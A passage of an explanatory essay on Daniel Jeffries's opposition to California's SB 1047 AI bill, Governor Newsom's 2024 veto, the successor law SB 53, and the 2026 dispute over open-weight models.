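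Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were the least hostile of these critics. They supported the bill's goals, praised its plan for a public computing cluster and asked Wiener for a clearer standard of assurance, firmer limits on the division's power to set thresholds, and a broader definition of open source AI that would include models released with some restrictions. A week later the August amendments dropped "reasonable assurance" and abolished the division, and the final text no longer defined open source AI. The three organisations had also asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure", which they did not get. Yacine Jernite, a Hugging Face researcher, had told Fortune that making developers more accountable fitted the company's earlier positions, but he was concerned that the drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

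Jeffries's complaints about vagueness and thresholds were common among the bill's critics, including some who wanted to repair it. He stood out for his hostility to the people behind the bill. His May post presented it as a deliberate plan to destroy open source AI. Ng also called it an attack on open source, but none of these other critics went as far as Jeffries.

### The letter to Newsom

After the bill passed, Jeffries signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto. A version dated 16 September 2023, evidently a mistake for 2024, lists 228 signatures, though at least four people appear twice. Jeffries's is 23rd. The other signatories include the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who signed as a professor at New York University.

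The letter says its signatories favour "thoughtful regulation" based on evidence. In his own, blunter message, printed below it, Jeffries calls SB 1047 an "innovation crushing bill" that has "gone too far" and warns, "We are threatening to become Europe here". He adds that Europe had that day released a "devastating report" showing that its regulations were killing its startups. He probably meant Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published on 9 September 2024, the day the bill reached Newsom. Draghi blamed excessive regulation, but also a shortage of risk capital and a fragmented market.

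Europe is also an awkward example for Jeffries. The EU's AI Act classifies most systems by their use, as he recommended California do, although it has separate rules for general-purpose models. It had entered into force only that August, and most of its duties did not yet apply, so it could hardly have caused the decline he described. Andreessen Horowitz had made a more concrete comparison in its letter to Wiener, citing decisions by Apple and Meta to withhold AI products from Europe, but the reports it cited linked Apple's decision to Europe's competition rules for large technology companies.

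Jeffries does not mention perjury, the board, the thresholds or the August amendments in his message, so it does not show whether the amendments had changed his view of any particular clause.

The September letter links Jeffries to other opponents more closely than their similar arguments do. It warns that the bill would "have a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but also on small business. Andreessen Horowitz had used almost the same sentence in an open letter in June, which Fortune quoted. Three people from the firm and its cryptocurrency arm signed the September letter, and whoever drafted it very probably copied the firm's wording or drew on the same source.

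Jeffries was an ally in that he publicly endorsed the same letter and demand as the other signatories. This does not show that he helped write the letter or planned a campaign with the firm. The letter names no organiser, and neither Ng nor Howard is listed as a signatory. It also had a public sign-up form, so Jeffries could have added his name without contacting its organisers.

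## The veto and what followed

Before deciding on SB 1047, Newsom said publicly that he worried about its chilling effect on open source, a concern Jeffries had raised in May. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open source, shutdown, derivative models or a developer's liability for other people's crimes. It mentions the Board of Frontier Models only when describing the bill.

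He objected mainly to the way the bill selected models. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

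This is close to what Jeffries had told Fortune in July, when he asked for rules on particular uses of AI. By his own count, Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, which was some of what Jeffries recommended. But the two men disagreed about the danger. Jeffries had called fear of AI "a con job", while Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. Newsom also wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and thought the state might have to act without Congress. His remark about smaller models points towards a broader law than SB 1047, one that could have reached many more developers of open-weight models.

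The bill placed duties on the developer of a covered model, not on a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions, so the complaint about basic functions exaggerates the bill's reach. Newsom was right that size and cost are only a rough guide to danger, but he did not explain how a test based on deployment would deal with someone who downloads a model to build a weapon.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be changed. He was most concerned that AI companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only unenforceable voluntary commitments.

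Newsom's two criticisms are less contradictory than Wiener made them sound, because a law regulating how models are used could cover dangerous small models without restricting harmless uses of large ones. Wiener's point about voluntary commitments was stronger, and Newsom conceded much of it when he called for "clear and enforceable" consequences.

Zvi Mowshowitz answered the veto message line by line and described the bill's safeguards as mostly a duty to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the final bill, which would also have let the Attorney General sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care. His description fits the law Newsom signed a year later much better.

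### Jeffries's part in the outcome

Jeffries has made no known statement about the veto, the bill's successor law or the 2026 dispute over open-weight models. He is also missing from the best-known list of people who helped defeat the bill, which Andrew Ng included in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to readers written within days of the veto. Ng thanked Martin Casado for organising "significant community efforts", Chris Lengerich for his legal analysis, and Garry Tan for rallying the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He also credited Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha, and mentioned the rapper MC Hammer as a supporter of the veto.

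Ng added that there were far too many others to name, so the omission doesn't prove that Jeffries had no effect. But other accounts also name people with more direct access to the governor. Roll Call (2024) listed Google, Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress among the opponents. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, had written to Newsom in August that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". Fortune (2024) reported that after the veto, Newsom proposed a group of researchers led by Li to work out guardrails for future legislation. Li had argued against the bill in Fortune.

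The bill's sponsors did not single Jeffries out either. In Wiener's press release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry", a description that fits Google and Andreessen Horowitz better than a startup founder.

Some of Jeffries's themes appeared in coverage of the veto. VentureBeat reported that the bill would have required companies to build in a "kill switch", without mentioning that the final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) included that limit, but wrongly applied it to liability as well. From the New World's *Need to Know*, an opponents' round-up, brought up Dan Hendrycks's 80 percent estimate of existential risk. Jeffries had attacked that estimate in May, but the round-up quoted the journalist Timothy B. Lee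 on it instead. Many critics used these arguments, so the coverage is not evidence of Jeffries's influence.

The timing of the June amendments, which came ten days after Jeffries's post, does not show that he prompted them. Jeremy Howard had written to the bill's authors in April, and the 25 percent cutoff for derivative models matched a proposal by Mowshowitz. Jeffries may have added to the pressure on legislators, but there is no evidence that he changed the bill's text or the governor's decision.

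### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would protect the public without holding back innovation. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Wiener's office, the bill put into effect the recommendations of the expert group Newsom had convened.

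Wiener himself described SB 1047 as a liability bill and SB 53 as a transparency bill, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. This gives Jeffries some support, since he had made liability central to his case, although Wiener never accepted that SB 1047 made developers answerable for every misuse of their models. The text of the new law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, differs from the vetoed bill on nearly every point that Jeffries had raised:

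| Jeffries's objection | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to stop copies under their control | No shutdown duty |
| Liability for others' misuse | Damages and penalties possible if a developer's breach led to critical harm | Penalties for breaking rules on disclosure, reporting and honesty, or the developer's own safety framework |
| Certification | Yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | No signed certification |
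| Oversight body | Nine-member board approving binding regulations | No board; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Rules based on size instead of use | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |

The change in liability matters most for open-weight models. Suppose again that a stranger fine-tunes a company's published model and uses it to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued the company for failing to take reasonable care, and the court could have awarded damages. SB 53 has no rules on derivative models and no such claim for damages. If the company has more than $500 million in revenue, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model. If it does this and meets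 its reporting duties, it owes no penalty under SB 53 for the stranger's attack.

The attack would probably not count as a catastrophe under the new law, SB 53. The definition requires more than $1 billion in property damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with $15 million for a first violation by the same company under SB 1047. The company could still face an ordinary negligence suit, because SB 53 leaves existing law in place.

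SB 53 does not prohibit publishing model weights. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a developer that publishes weights must release a transparency report no later than the model. The framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased" weights from theft, so this requirement does not cover published ones. A company could promise in its framework never to publish the weights of a model with certain dangerous abilities, and the state could then penalise it for breaking the promise. But the company decides what to promise, and the law does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

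The law replaces the officer's certification with a ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This change largely deals with the earlier worries about honest mistakes and padded reports.

Jeffries's complaint that officials could change the rules "overnight" also mostly doesn't apply to SB 53. The Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the Legislature change them. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's. The law provides for a 14-member appointed consortium, but only to plan a public computing cluster, and the consortium dissolves after delivering its report.

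SB 53 is still open to an objection that Jeffries and Newsom shared, because it selects models by computing power, at the same threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of what they are for. It drops the minimum training cost, although its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. In their findings, legislators acknowledged Newsom's point that smaller companies' models might one day be dangerous, but left it for future legislation. Either Newsom had come to accept a test based on size, or he had objected to the duties SB 1047 attached to it more than his veto message suggested.

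### Open-weight models in 2026

By 2026 the dispute over open weights had moved to Washington, and much of it concerned China. The newsletter Interconnects described a meeting on 9 June that touched on how a planned federal programme would treat open models. A representative of Reflection AI, an American company that plans to release such models, argued for exemptions based on the models' capabilities. The newsletter warned that the government was likely to ban or indefinitely delay the most capable open-weight models.

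In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. Companies were already switching from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Reports then spread that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would restrict models by country of origin rather than by size or use.

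The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies. Much like Jeffries's 2023 essay, it begins with the pioneers of open source software, whose work now supports most of the internet. The comparison with open source software is no stronger here than in his essay. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told journalists the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing", but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not directly say he opposed a ban.

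Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's statement called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". SB 1047's supporters had made a similar distinction in 2024. Critics still distrusted such conditions. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

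Jeffries predicted that SB 1047 would destroy open source AI, but the bill never took effect, so the spread of open-weight models since 2024 cannot show whether he was right. Open models have done well without the bill, which is consistent with his forecast but also with the view that the bill would have made little difference. SB 53 does not test the forecast either, because it lacks the shutdown and liability provisions on which he based it. Even if SB 1047 had become law, the evidence would have been hard to interpret. The leading American companies kept their strongest models closed without it, and if they had done so under the bill, its critics could easily have blamed the law for a commercial decision. Many of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies, and California might have struggled to enforce the law against them.
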